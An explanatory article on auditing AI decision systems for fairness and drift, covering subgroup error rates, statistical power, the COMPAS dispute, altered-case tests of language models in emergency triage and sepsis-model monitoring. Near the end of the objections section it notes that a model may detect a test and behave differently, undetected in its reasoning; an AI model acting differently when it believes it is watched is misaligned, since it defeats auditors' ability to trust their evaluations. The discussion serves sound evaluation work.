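An auditor should decide which groups to compare, and which error would harm them most, before seeing any results. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine*, a systematic review, recommends that hospitals list the groups in advance, including groups defined by age, sex, ethnicity, language and relevant illnesses. Hospitals should also set a minimum performance for every group, and not use the system for any group where it performs below that level. None of the reviewed studies had set such a minimum, and only one reported results by group in the recommended way.

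For each group, the auditor calculates the miss rate (the share of cases needing action that the system missed) and the false-alarm rate (the share of other cases in which it called for action). The auditor also checks calibration, because a model can rank patients equally well in two groups but overestimate the risk in one. According to the review, this kind of error is the most likely to change triage decisions.

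A single overall score can hide all of this. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) describes an audit of a model that a Latin American country developed to identify children at risk of serious harm. The model had an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.94. This means that if it compared a child whom the authorities later separated from their family with one whom they did not, it would rank the separated child as higher risk 94% of the time. But at the threshold in use, it detected only 73% of the separated children.

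The model also flagged children with national citizenship at 1.62 times the rate of foreign children. A flag was supposed to bring help, and the auditors suspect that the model overlooked migrant children because many have no national identification number and so rarely appear in the data. If a flag meant punishment, the same difference would look like bias against citizens. The institutions that commissioned the audit received it in March 2020 and never published it.

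In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) audited about 497,000 records from Barcelona's public employment agency, where staff search a commercial platform for candidates and draw up shortlists for employers. Women and men had almost identical results overall, but for mid-salary jobs women's shortlisting rate was 0.786 times men's. US regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. People aged 55 and over make up 15.6% of the city's labour force but didn't appear in the records, and an audit that compared only the groups in the data could not have found their absence.

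The Barcelona figures are selection rates, not error rates. The records don't include candidates' skills or experience, so they can't show whether the agency passed over suitable people. A gap in selection rates is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the decisions were wrong.

Gender was also missing from 24% of the records. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) notes that some groups may be more likely than others to have missing labels. Suppose an agency shortlists 100 of 1,000 women, but 300 of the women it rejects left the gender field blank. The records will then show that it shortlisted 14% of women (100 of 700) instead of 10%. An audit should therefore report how many labels are missing and, if possible, whether rejected people are more likely to lack them.

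### How many cases each group needs

Suppose a system catches 90% of heart attacks in men and 80% in women. For an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of confirmed heart attacks needed in each group is about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2) / (0.9 − 0.8)² = 196

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% probability of detection. The middle term reflects how much the two rates vary by chance. Detecting a difference half as large, between 90% and 85%, would require almost 700 confirmed cases in each group.

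Only cases that needed action count here. If 2% of patients have the condition, each group must include about 10,000 patients to yield 200 such cases. A hospital may see 10,000 women in a few months but take decades to see as many speakers of a less common language.

The auditor should also report a confidence interval for every gap between groups. If the system catches 180 of 200 heart attacks in men and 160 of 200 in women, the gap is 10 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 3 to 17. If it catches 45 of 50 in men and 40 of 50 in women, the gap is still 10 points, but the interval runs from −4 to +24. The smaller audit can't rule out that the system's miss rate is 24 percentage points higher for women than for men.

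Repeated records of the same person also provide less information than the same number of records from different people. The face-search test ran 3,914 searches for people who weren't in the database, but its volunteers included only 60 Black women. The standard error of the false-match rate for Black women was 2.6 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be from 5% to 15%, though even 5% is far above the rate for white people.

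### Correcting for the number of groups

With 20 independent comparisons, each tested at the 5% significance level, the chance of at least one significant gap by luck alone is 64%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% level by the number of comparisons. This keeps the chance of any false finding at or below 5%, but it misses many real gaps.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. The auditor sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is no larger than its position in the list times 0.05/*m*. The gaps with that p-value and all those before it count as findings. If the tests are independent, on average at most 5% of the findings will be false.

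The National Physical Laboratory gives p-values for 12 main comparisons by sex, ethnicity and age, and five are below 0.05. With a Bonferroni correction, three of these would remain significant, and with Benjamini–Hochberg, four would. Under both, the overall difference in false matches between women and men (p = 0.025) would no longer be significant. The laboratory decided it didn't need a correction, and its main findings about ethnicity, which have p-values below 0.001, would hold either way. The overall difference between the sexes describes the problem poorly anyway, since Asian women had a slightly lower false-match rate than Asian men.

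Corrections matter much more when an audit covers hundreds of decisions. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) studied 4.2 million job applications that the company pymetrics had screened with algorithms based on how applicants played online games. The algorithms recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants. The overall ratio of 0.90 passes the four-fifths rule, but US guidelines apply the rule to each job separately.

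| | Black applicants | Hispanic applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Positions with enough data | 772 | 748 |
| Significant ratio below 0.8 | 17.6% | 6.1% |
| The same after Benjamini–Hochberg | 10.6% | 0.8% |

After the correction, most of the apparent failures for Black applicants remain, but most of those for Hispanic applicants could be due to chance. About 60% of applicants had no recorded race, and the correction can't make up for that missing data. The study, like the Barcelona audit, also measures selection rates rather than errors.

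### Searching for groups that nobody named

The worst errors may affect a group that no one thought to check, such as older women who arrive at night without a fever. Reviewers can look for such groups by calculating the error rate for every combination of recorded traits, or by training a second model to predict where the system makes mistakes. If the second model is a decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of yes/no questions, each branch describes a group that may have a high error rate.

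The number of groups grows quickly as traits are combined. Two sexes, four age bands, five ethnic groups, two languages and three kinds of insurance give 1,079 groups, counting those that leave some traits unspecified. If the system were equally good for everyone, about 54 of them would differ significantly from the average by chance at the 5% level.

*Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) proposes a method for testing many groups at once. On data from COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict reoffending, the method flagged Black men under 25 for a higher rate of positive predictions than white defendants. This finding is more specific than a comparison by race alone, but a higher rate doesn't by itself show that the predictions were wrong.

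*Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements do not measurably improve 30-day ICU mortality prediction* includes an audit of a model that predicts deaths in intensive care. The audit flagged five groups but did not correct for the number of groups examined. The finding for patients aged 80 or over looks reliable because their AUC was 0.85, with an interval of 0.83 to 0.87 that excludes the AUC of 0.90 for all patients. The intervals for the smaller groups included 0.90.

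In a large search, the worst-looking group's result is usually partly bad luck, so its error rate tends to improve on new data even if nobody changes the system. It's therefore safer to search one half of the records and test the few most worrying groups on the other half. With five groups to test, a Bonferroni correction would require a p-value below 0.01, rather than the 0.00005 needed when testing all 1,079. However, splitting the records may leave too few cases in a small group. A hospital's doctors can still look through the records of a group that seems to be doing badly without waiting for statistical proof.

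### Why measures of fairness conflict

Even with plenty of data, an auditor may find that a system is fair by one measure and unfair by another. Suppose two groups have 1,000 people each, and 50% of group A and 20% of group B will reoffend (the groups' base rates). A tool misses 30% of future reoffenders in each group, and 70% of the people it flags in each group do reoffend (its precision).

| | Group A | Group B |
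|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged | 350 | 140 |
| All flagged | 500 | 200 |
| False alarms | 150 | 60 |
| Will not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| False-alarm rate | 30% | 7.5% |

Among people who will not reoffend, the tool is four times as likely to flag someone in group A as someone in group B. Its designers can't change this ratio without changing the precision or the miss rate in at least one group.

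The same steps give a general formula. In a group of *N* people with base rate *p*, a tool with miss rate *m* correctly flags *Np*(1 − *m*) people. If its precision is *v*, it also raises (1 − *v*)/*v* false alarms for each correct flag. Dividing the false alarms by the *N*(1 − *p*) people who will not reoffend gives

false-alarm rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × (1 − *m*)

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) uses this relation to show that precision, miss rate and false-alarm rate can't all be equal for two groups whose base rates differ. The only useful exception is a tool whose flags are always right.

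Equal error rates can also produce unequal precision when base rates differ. If a tool misses 30% of positive cases and has a false-alarm rate of 10% in both groups, its precision is 87.5% where the base rate is 50% but only 64% where it is 20%. An auditor who looked only at precision might wrongly conclude that the tool makes more errors in the second group. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* sensibly compares the model's performance with each group's rate of sepsis. Performance closely followed that rate, with no major deviations by age, sex, race or ethnicity.

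The formula still allows a more accurate tool to reduce both false alarms and misses. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) argues against the assumption that fewer false alarms always lead to more misses. In the example above, raising precision to 90% with the same miss rate would lower the false-alarm rates to 7.8% and 1.9%. The ratio between the groups would still be four to one, but far fewer people would suffer false alarms.

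### The COMPAS dispute

This conflict became widely known in 2016 through an argument about COMPAS. The news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and checked who was arrested again within two years. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* counts 5 or more as higher risk.

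| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Not rearrested, low risk | 990 | 1,139 |
| Not rearrested, higher risk | 805 | 349 |
| Rearrested, low risk | 532 | 461 |
| Rearrested, higher risk | 1,369 | 505 |
| False-alarm rate | 44.8% | 23.5% |
| Miss rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Precision | 63.0% | 59.1% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants because, among defendants who were not rearrested, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a higher-risk score. The gap in these false-alarm rates is 21 percentage points, with an interval from 18 to 25, so chance is very unlikely to explain it.

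The developer, Northpointe, rejected the conclusion. *Response to ProPublica*, published under the company's later brand, Equivant, defends COMPAS on the grounds of "predictive parity", or equal precision. The gap in precision is only 4 points, with an interval from about zero to 8. Northpointe also argued that a given score means roughly the same chance of reoffending for defendants of any race. ProPublica replied that although about 60% of higher-risk predictions were right for both groups, the wrong predictions harmed Black defendants much more often.

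ProPublica and Northpointe both described the data correctly. The recorded rearrest rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. With those rates, a tool with a precision of 61% and a miss rate of 35% in both groups would have had false-alarm rates of about 44% and 27%. So most of the gap ProPublica found follows from the different rearrest rates and from equal precision, the property Northpointe considered fair. The rest arises because COMPAS missed a smaller share of rearrested Black defendants than of rearrested white defendants.

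*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica's dataset contained too many reoffenders because of a processing error. Correcting the error lowers the overall reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2% and lowers precision. But it barely changes the false-alarm and miss rates, so ProPublica's central finding still holds.

Statistics alone can't decide which measure a court should use. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues against treating equal false-alarm rates as a measure of fairness. One reason to agree is that equalizing the rates might require a court to use different thresholds for different races, and so treat people with the same risk differently. But a defendant who would never have reoffended gains nothing from the score being equally precise for each group. Chouldechova shows that if a high score brings a harsher penalty, unequal error rates lead to harsher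 treatment of one group even among people who behave the same way afterwards.

The main measure should probably depend on what a flag does to people. The false-alarm rate deserves the most weight when a flag can put them in jail, and the miss rate does when it brings them treatment. Calibration matters in both cases because any sensible threshold depends on it. An auditor should choose the main measure in advance, because the same model can count as fair or unfair depending on the measure, as Lighthouse Reports notes in its investigation of a welfare-fraud model.

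All these measures also depend on what counts as a positive case. ProPublica and Northpointe both used new arrests, which reflect policing as well as crime. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same behaviour, the recorded base rates exaggerate the difference between groups, and some flags counted as correct are false alarms. Finding a better outcome to measure can therefore matter more than choosing among fairness measures, as it did for a health algorithm that, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, treated past spending as a sign of illness.

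### How missing outcomes distort an audit

In bail cases, an audit can be misleading even if the records are accurate, because they show how defendants behaved only if they were released. This is the selective labels problem. Suppose a model wrongly flags 300 of every 1,000 defendants who would cause no trouble, in group A and group B alike. Judges jail 200 of group A's 300 flagged defendants but only 100 of group B's, and release everyone else. Among those released, the recorded false-alarm rate will be 100 in 800 (12.5%) for group A and 200 in 900 (22%) for group B. The model will seem to favour the group that the judges treat worse.

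Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, corrected for this in 595,186 New York City cases, which the courts had assigned almost at random to 268 judges. They trained a model to predict misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest, without using defendants' race as an input. They then estimated how often the model would recommend release for white and Black defendants who would behave the same way if released.

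To include the defendants whom judges had jailed, they extrapolated across judges much as Angelova and colleagues did, but separately for each race. They extrapolated two rates measured among released defendants, the share who committed misconduct and the share who committed misconduct after the model had recommended releasing them.

The model recommended release for white defendants 10.4 percentage points more often than for Black defendants when its threshold was set to match the city's actual release rate of 73%. Part of this gap reflects a difference in estimated misconduct rates, which were 34.6% for white defendants and 43.6% for Black defendants. A gap of 7.9 points, or 76% of the original, remained between white and Black defendants who would behave the same way. A simpler model, inspired by a widely used risk assessment, had a gap of 6.7 points.

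The estimates imply that the model would release 65% of the white defendants who would commit misconduct, but only 49% of the Black defendants who would. Among defendants who would not commit misconduct, the gap in release rates was only one to three points and not statistically significant. The model's unequal treatment was therefore mostly leniency towards white defendants who would commit misconduct, which an audit of false alarms alone could easily have missed.

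Using only released defendants would have lowered the estimate by 1.2 points, so missing outcomes caused little distortion in New York. They could matter more elsewhere, because New York's judges released almost three-quarters of defendants, and a court that jailed most defendants would have far fewer outcomes to analyze.

Arnold and colleagues call the gap discrimination even if it comes from accurate predictions about groups with different base rates. People who share Northpointe's view of fairness would reject that label, but a model can be accurate without the gap. In *Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2025) removed the differences in the model's inputs between Black and white defendants who would behave alike. This eliminated discrimination by their definition, and correcting for the missing outcomes also made the predictions more accurate.

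### Auditing the people as well

An AI system with unequal error rates may still be an improvement on the people it replaced. Suppose doctors missed 25% of heart attacks in women and 22% in men, and an AI misses 20% in women and 10% in men. The gap has grown from 3 points to 10, but the AI misses fewer heart attacks in both groups. An auditor who examined only the AI might recommend withdrawing it, which would harm both groups. The audit should therefore also cover the earlier human decisions, using the same groups, outcomes and measures.

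Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, did this for New York's judges. They attribute about two-thirds of the gap in release rates between white and Black defendants to unequal treatment of people with the same potential for misconduct. They found evidence of both racial bias and judgements based on real differences in average risk. The judges' lower share doesn't show that they discriminated less than the model, whose figure was 76%, because the two figures are shares of different gaps. That comparison requires both gaps in percentage points, at the same release rate.

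Where people decide with the AI's advice, the auditor also needs to compare overrides by group. A model with equal error rates across groups can still lead to unequal decisions if, for instance, doctors dismiss more of its correct alarms about women than about men. The emergency-medicine review recommends tracking overrides by patient group and by the clinician's seniority, and making a named person in the hospital responsible for the audit.

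## Testing a system with altered cases

An audit of records may show that a system misses more heart attacks in women than in men, but it seldom shows why. The women may have had vaguer symptoms, arrived later or had shorter notes. In an altered-case test, researchers give the system the same case twice with one detail changed, such as the patient's sex or income, and count how often the decision changes. Because nothing else differs, a consistent change must be due to that detail.

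The detail can also concern how the case is presented. Researchers may reverse the order of the answer options, add a misleading first diagnosis, or ask whether to refrain from an action instead of whether to take it. A sound test has five steps:

1. Choose the decision and the detail, and write down in advance which changes would be medically justified.
2. Write each case in two versions that differ only in that detail. If possible, both should mention it ("high income" and "low income"), in about the same number of words.
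3. Run both versions in separate conversations, with the settings that the system will have in use.
4. Run identical versions again to measure the noise.
5. Count the changes in each direction, and check whether the split is more uneven than chance would produce.

### Counting changes in both directions

Suppose researchers change one detail in each of 1,000 emergency cases, and the model then rates 40 patients as more urgent than before and 15 as less urgent. Some ratings also change when the researchers rerun the unaltered cases.

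| | Detail changed | Identical repeat |
|---|---|---|
| More urgent | 40 | 27 |
| Less urgent | 15 | 25 |
| Any change | 5.5% | 5.2% |
| Net shift | 2.5 points | 0.2 points |

A quick form of McNemar's test divides the difference between the two counts by the square root of their sum, which gives a paired z:

(40 − 15) / √(40 + 15) = 3.4

If there were no real effect, a split this uneven would occur only about once in 1,000 tests. The 95% interval for the net shift is about 1 to 4 percentage points. For the identical repeats, z is 0.3.

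Researchers who looked only at the share of changed decisions would compare 5.5% with 5.2% and probably conclude that the detail did nothing. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, show why this share is such a poor measure. Suppose a model rates a patient as urgent 10% of the time without the detail and 20% of the time with it. Two runs, one of each version, will differ in

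0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 26%

of cases. Two identical runs will differ 18% of the time for the original version and 32% for the altered one, or 25% on average. Doubling the chance of an urgent rating therefore adds only one point, which is the square of the change in probability (0.1² = 0.01).

Repeating only the unaltered version can be even more misleading. If the detail raises the chance of an urgent rating from 50% to 90%, the two versions will differ in 50% of cases, exactly as often as two runs of the original. The direction of the changes would reveal the effect, because 45% of pairs would become more urgent and only 5% less urgent. But a net shift can miss effects that differ between types of case. If a detail makes chest pain seem more urgent and back pain less urgent, the effects may cancel out, so researchers should also look at each type separately.

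### How much models disagree with themselves

Bellibatlu and colleagues ran 16 artificial cases ten times each through a clinical AI agent, a system that takes a series of steps such as ordering tests and prescribing. Pairs of identical runs led to different decisions 8.7% of the time. The rate was 2.2% for moving a patient to intensive care, but 17.9% for advising caution with controlled drugs, because the agent had no criteria for when to give that advice. Across six models, the overall rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. With only 16 cases, these rates may not apply to other hospitals' patients.

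Newer models still sometimes give different answers to the same case. In August 2026, Cai, Bi and colleagues (2026) gave each of 50 cases to six models three times for *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*. GPT-5.6 Sol recommended the same level of care all three times in 94% of cases, and Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 78%. If two of the three answers matched in every inconsistent case, any two runs would have differed, on average, in about 4% of cases for GPT-5.6 Sol and 15% for Claude Opus 4.8.

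Lowering a model's temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it picks each word, reduces the noise but doesn't always remove it. At a temperature of zero, three of the four models that Bellibatlu and colleagues ran on local machines gave the same answer each time they were given the same case, but a vendor-hosted model did not. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), which swaps patients' gender and first name in 9,346 emergency cases, therefore checks for this noise by having Gemini 3 Flash judge 500 cases twice at zero temperature with identical input.

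### Patients' backgrounds in emergency care

In April 2025, *Nature Medicine* published an altered-case test by Mahmud Omar and colleagues. They gave nine language models 1,000 emergency cases, each repeated with 32 different patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations (Mount Sinai, *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*). Half the cases were real and half artificial (AIM Research, *Not All Patients Are Equal in the Eyes of AI*).

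For patients with the same symptoms, the models recommended CT and MRI scans more often if the patient had a high income, and no further testing more often if the patient had a low income. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* adds that the models more often sent patients described as Black, unhoused or LGBTQIA+ for urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments.

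Bias against poorer patients would be hard to detect by reading the answers one at a time, because "no further testing" looks reasonable until someone compares it with the answer for a richer patient. In *HIVMedQA* (2025), nearly all models got perfect scores on an automated check for demographic bias, but the check looked at answers individually, so the scores are weak evidence that the models would treat different patients alike.

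The effects differed greatly between decisions. An earlier version of the study, *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2024), used 500 artificial cases and 23 backgrounds. It measured how far, on average, each group's score was from the score for the same cases without a label. Depending on the model, this distance was 0.7% to 2.3% of the scale for urgency and 2.2% to 25.0% for mental health assessments.

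Noise alone would make this measure greater than zero, because a distance can't be negative. The earlier version did not control for variation between runs, so some of the small differences in urgency may be noise, but the largest differences in mental health assessments are much harder to explain that way. Bellibatlu and colleagues report that, for the published study, Omar's team ran 100 cases five times and found no significant difference between repetitions. This suggests that the averages were stable, but individual decisions could still have changed often in both directions.

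In one of the 2024 cases, a 45-year-old had back pain after lifting a heavy box. Compared with the unlabelled version, at least five of the nine models began recommending a mental health assessment when the case described the patient as gay or transgender, but also when it described the patient as heterosexual. Mentioning sexual orientation at all may have prompted the recommendation, but that can't be the whole explanation, because LGBTQIA+ patients received it about 32% more often than heterosexual patients did.

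A newer model did no better on the same kind of test. In *New Model, Old Risks?*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-5 on 500 emergency cases with 32 labels. GPT-5 recommended mental health screening in 100% of cases for several LGBTQIA+ labels, while GPT-4o recommended it in 41% to 73% of cases for comparable groups.

*When Names Change Verdicts* (2026) reports much smaller effects for some 2026 models. Its 3,000 cases cover ten fields, including hiring, with changes such as replacing "James Smith" with "Jamal Washington". Claude Opus 4.6 changed 1.3% of its decisions and GLM-5 changed 1.1%. Any overall bias in these cases was therefore at most about one percentage point, because a net shift can't be larger than the share of decisions that change.

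This doesn't overturn Omar's findings, because a name is a subtler cue than an explicit label and most of the decisions were not medical. The newer models may also be less biased. Testing them on Omar's cases would help separate these explanations.

### Misleading suggestions

Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to an early suggestion. To test for it, researchers can add a wrong diagnosis from a referring doctor to some cases and measure how much accuracy falls. They should add a correct diagnosis to other cases, because a model that ignored every suggestion would lose useful evidence.

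Cai and colleagues describe a study by Ramaswamy and colleagues, who ran 960 tests of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's service for health questions. When family or friends played down the symptoms, its recommendations for borderline cases changed significantly, mostly towards less urgent care. Several models also scored lower in *HIVMedQA* when the researchers rewrote questions to encourage errors such as favouring the existing treatment. When Omar's team inserted one invented medical detail into ordinary cases, GPT-5 accepted or elaborated on it in 65% of runs, and GPT-4o did so in 53%.

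These shifts can be far larger than the random variation between identical runs. In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026), attempts to influence models' triage choices shifted those choices by 15.0 percentage points on average, while two identical runs differed by 1.1 points.

These figures don't measure whether doctors would resist misleading suggestions better than the model. A fair comparison would give doctors the same altered cases, but a doctor who sees both versions of a case will probably notice the change. Each doctor should therefore see only one version of each case, which makes the test much larger. If 30% of patients normally get an urgent rating, detecting a rise of 2.5 percentage points takes about 5,400 independent judgements of each version. A model can judge both versions, so about 700 pairs would be enough if its decisions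 changed as often as in the example above.

Doctors may well have some of the same biases. Bellibatlu and colleagues cite evidence, later contested, that patients' race and sex influenced recommendations for cardiac catheterisation, a heart procedure. In their 2024 study, Omar and colleagues cite research in which clinicians flagged LGBTQIA+ and unhoused patients for mental health needs disproportionately often, sometimes regardless of their psychological state. A model with such biases may be no worse than current practice, but it could spread them to hospitals whose doctors don't have them.

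### Omission bias and the lean towards "no"

Cheung, Maier and Lieder gave people and models the same test for omission bias, a preference for doing nothing even when acting would be better, in a study published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025. Dolan (2025) describes the four experiments in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*.

In the first, 285 Americans and four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, answered 13 moral dilemmas, such as whether to allow an assisted suicide. The models favoured inaction more strongly than the people did, even when acting might help more people, and whether or not acting broke a moral rule. In nine other problems, which set self-interest against the good of a group, the models were more altruistic than the people.

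The second experiment, with 474 people, added logically equivalent rewordings of the questions. Most models tended to answer "no", so their advice could reverse when the question was reversed. People did not show this tendency. *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (2024), a preprint of the study, also tested 491 people on everyday dilemmas from the website Reddit, and the models showed both biases again. In the last experiment, a version of Llama 3.1 trained to be a chatbot had both biases, while the version without that training did not.

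A preference for inaction and a preference for "no" are easy to confuse. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a driver who has hit a deer, which is now suffering, and a friend who knows how to put it down. The first two questions below follow the paper's design, and the other two are added to separate the two biases.

| Situation | Question | Answer if biased towards inaction | Answer if biased towards "no" |
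|---|---|---|---|
| Friend is waiting | Will you ask the friend to put it down? | No | No |
| Friend is about to act | Will you stop the friend? | No | No |
| Friend is about to act | Will you let the friend go ahead? | Yes | No |
| Friend is waiting | Will you leave the deer as it is? | Yes | No |

Lee and colleagues gave eight mostly older or small models 218 such pairs of dilemmas. The models answered "no" to both versions in 6% to 55% of pairs, so that the deer, for example, would live in one version and die in the other. Lee and colleagues call this omission bias, but because "no" always meant inaction, a bias towards the word "no" could produce the same result.

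Lee and colleagues also chose dilemmas likely to provoke the bias. The average rate was about 30% for these dilemmas and 17% for a random sample from the larger set. The model with the lowest rate, Gemini 2.0 Flash, answered "yes" to both versions in 23% of pairs, so it had partly replaced one inconsistency with another. Larger models usually did better than smaller ones from the same developer. The study tested no people, so its results can't show whether the gap between models and people has closed.

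Not all models lean towards inaction. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports the answers to 1,000 identical requests about the trolley problem, in which pulling a lever would divert a runaway trolley. GPT-4o answered "yes" to pulling the lever 41.5% of the time and "no" 30.7%, while o1-mini answered "yes" 99.2% of the time. Both models date from 2024.

*LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* objects that people's mental shortcuts often work well, so removing them from a model may not improve its decisions. The objection is reasonable when omission bias is treated as an error, because someone who believes that causing a death is worse than allowing one can consistently answer "no" to the first two questions about the deer.

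But no moral view justifies both refusing to stop the friend and refusing to let the friend go ahead, so the lean towards "no" is the clearer fault. Oh and Demberg (2025) found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that models' moral choices can also change when the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" become "(A)" and "(B)", which no moral view justifies either.

### Objections to altered-case tests

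Some of the details researchers change are medically relevant. A patient without a home may need a hospital bed because there is nowhere safe to recover, so a higher admission rate for unhoused patients isn't necessarily bias. GPT-4o's explanations for its mental health recommendations often described the groups concerned as more vulnerable. But two physicians who reviewed 2024 cases where most models had changed their recommendation found no clinical need for an assessment. Differences by income are the hardest to defend, since a patient's income doesn't change what a scan could show.

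Bellibatlu and colleagues deal with this problem by listing in advance which details could justify which decisions, and excluding those combinations from claims of bias. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) instead instructs the models to consider only clinical severity and ignore details such as race, insurance and housing. Any consistent change in their decisions when those details are altered then violates the instruction. But this test may understate the bias of a system used in a hospital that gives it no such instruction.

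Another objection is that artificial cases may not predict how a system treats real patients. They are often short and tidy, and in the 2024 study by Omar and colleagues another language model wrote them. *When Names Change Verdicts* built 300 cases from ProPublica's COMPAS data, and GPT-5.2 changed its decisions more often on these than on the artificial cases. Artificial cases can therefore make a model look more consistent than it is. A hospital can reduce this problem by altering copies of its own records and running them with its own settings.

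Finally, a model may detect that it is being tested. Notes on back pain rarely mention the patient's sexual orientation, and a model trained to avoid discrimination might answer one that does more carefully than an ordinary note. The test would then understate the bias. If only the labelled version looks like a test, the results could also suggest a bias that doesn't exist. This is another reason to mention orientation in both versions.

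Researchers can search a model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, but a model may detect a test without mentioning it. A better check is to mix altered cases with ordinary ones during shadow running, in the same format, and see whether the altered detail has the same effect as in an obvious test. GPT-5.2 made less consistent decisions on the real COMPAS cases than on artificial ones. This could be because it detected that the artificial cases were a test, or because the real cases were harder to decide.

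## Watching a deployed system for deterioration

A system that passes every test before release can still deteriorate afterwards, because the cases, records, software or people around it change. Engineers call this drift. *High Time for Pathology AI* cites research by Vela and colleagues that found deterioration in 91% of 128 combinations of models and datasets from several fields. The paper treats deterioration as a risk rather than a certainty, and warns against reading the 91% as a forecast for pathology tools. According to *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025), only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration include a plan for monitoring after release.

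### How a system gets worse

*The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) lists many ways a deployed system can deteriorate in hospitals. The patients may change, for instance when a city hospital buys rural practices. The same data can also change meaning. When a laboratory adopts a more sensitive blood test for heart damage, a detectable result is less alarming than it was when the model was trained. When insurers paid more for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, hospitals recorded it more often.

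A supplier may also update the model without telling its users. Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026), in *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, point out that such an update creates a new version even if the product keeps its name. Hospitals can detect these updates by regularly running a fixed set of cases and checking whether the answers change more than they do between repeated runs of the same version. But this doesn't test how well the system performs on new kinds of patient.

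Finally, people adapt to the system. Finlayson and colleagues mention a computer aid for reading mammograms that made radiologists worse at detecting disease because they relied on it too much. The combined performance of human and AI can therefore deteriorate even if the software doesn't change.

### What to watch, and how late each signal arrives

| Signal | Typical delay | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
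| Inputs, such as patients' ages or missing test results | Hours | Changes in what the data mean |
| Outputs, such as the share of patients flagged | Hours | Errors that leave the share unchanged |
| Overrides | Hours to days | Errors that users accept |
| Complaints and incident reports | Days to months | Errors that nobody notices or reports |
| Independent review of a random sample | Days to weeks | Very rare errors |
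| Confirmed outcomes | Weeks to years | Outcomes that the decision prevented or hid |

Slow reporting can add to these delays. *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care* (Hubig, Lack and Mansmann, 2020) describes a German system that reviews hospitals' results once a year, so up to 18 months can pass between an event and any response.

The fastest signals show that something has changed, but not whether decisions have become worse. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, a study of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals, detected important changes without using any outcomes, including changes in patient demographics, admission sources and laboratory tests. Confirmed outcomes can't replace this monitoring. In tests on medical images, including X-rays from the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world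 medical imaging data* found that accuracy alone was a poor guide to whether the inputs had changed.

Overrides are hard to interpret. A rise could mean the system is getting worse or users trust it less, and a fall could mean users have stopped checking. The bail studies also showed that many overrides are mistakes.

### The Epic sepsis model

The Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals have used to warn staff about sepsis, shows how useful a simple count of outputs can be. In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital paused the alerts after nurses reported too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the weeks before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case, and found that the share of patients with an alert on a given day had risen from 9% to 21% within three weeks.

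The increase arose partly because hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which left fewer but sicker patients. With the same number of alerts, the drop in patients alone would have raised the share to about 14%. But daily alerts also rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. Some of the extra alerts may have been right, since many COVID-19 patients were gravely ill, but Wong and colleagues didn't measure accuracy.

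The model also ranked patients by risk less accurately than Epic had reported, a problem that was not drift. Michigan researchers tested it on almost 40,000 hospital stays from before the pandemic and published the results in 2021. Its AUC, which measures this ranking, was 0.63, compared with Epic's reported 0.76 to 0.83. At the alert threshold the researchers tested, the model flagged 18% of all patients but missed two-thirds of those with sepsis.

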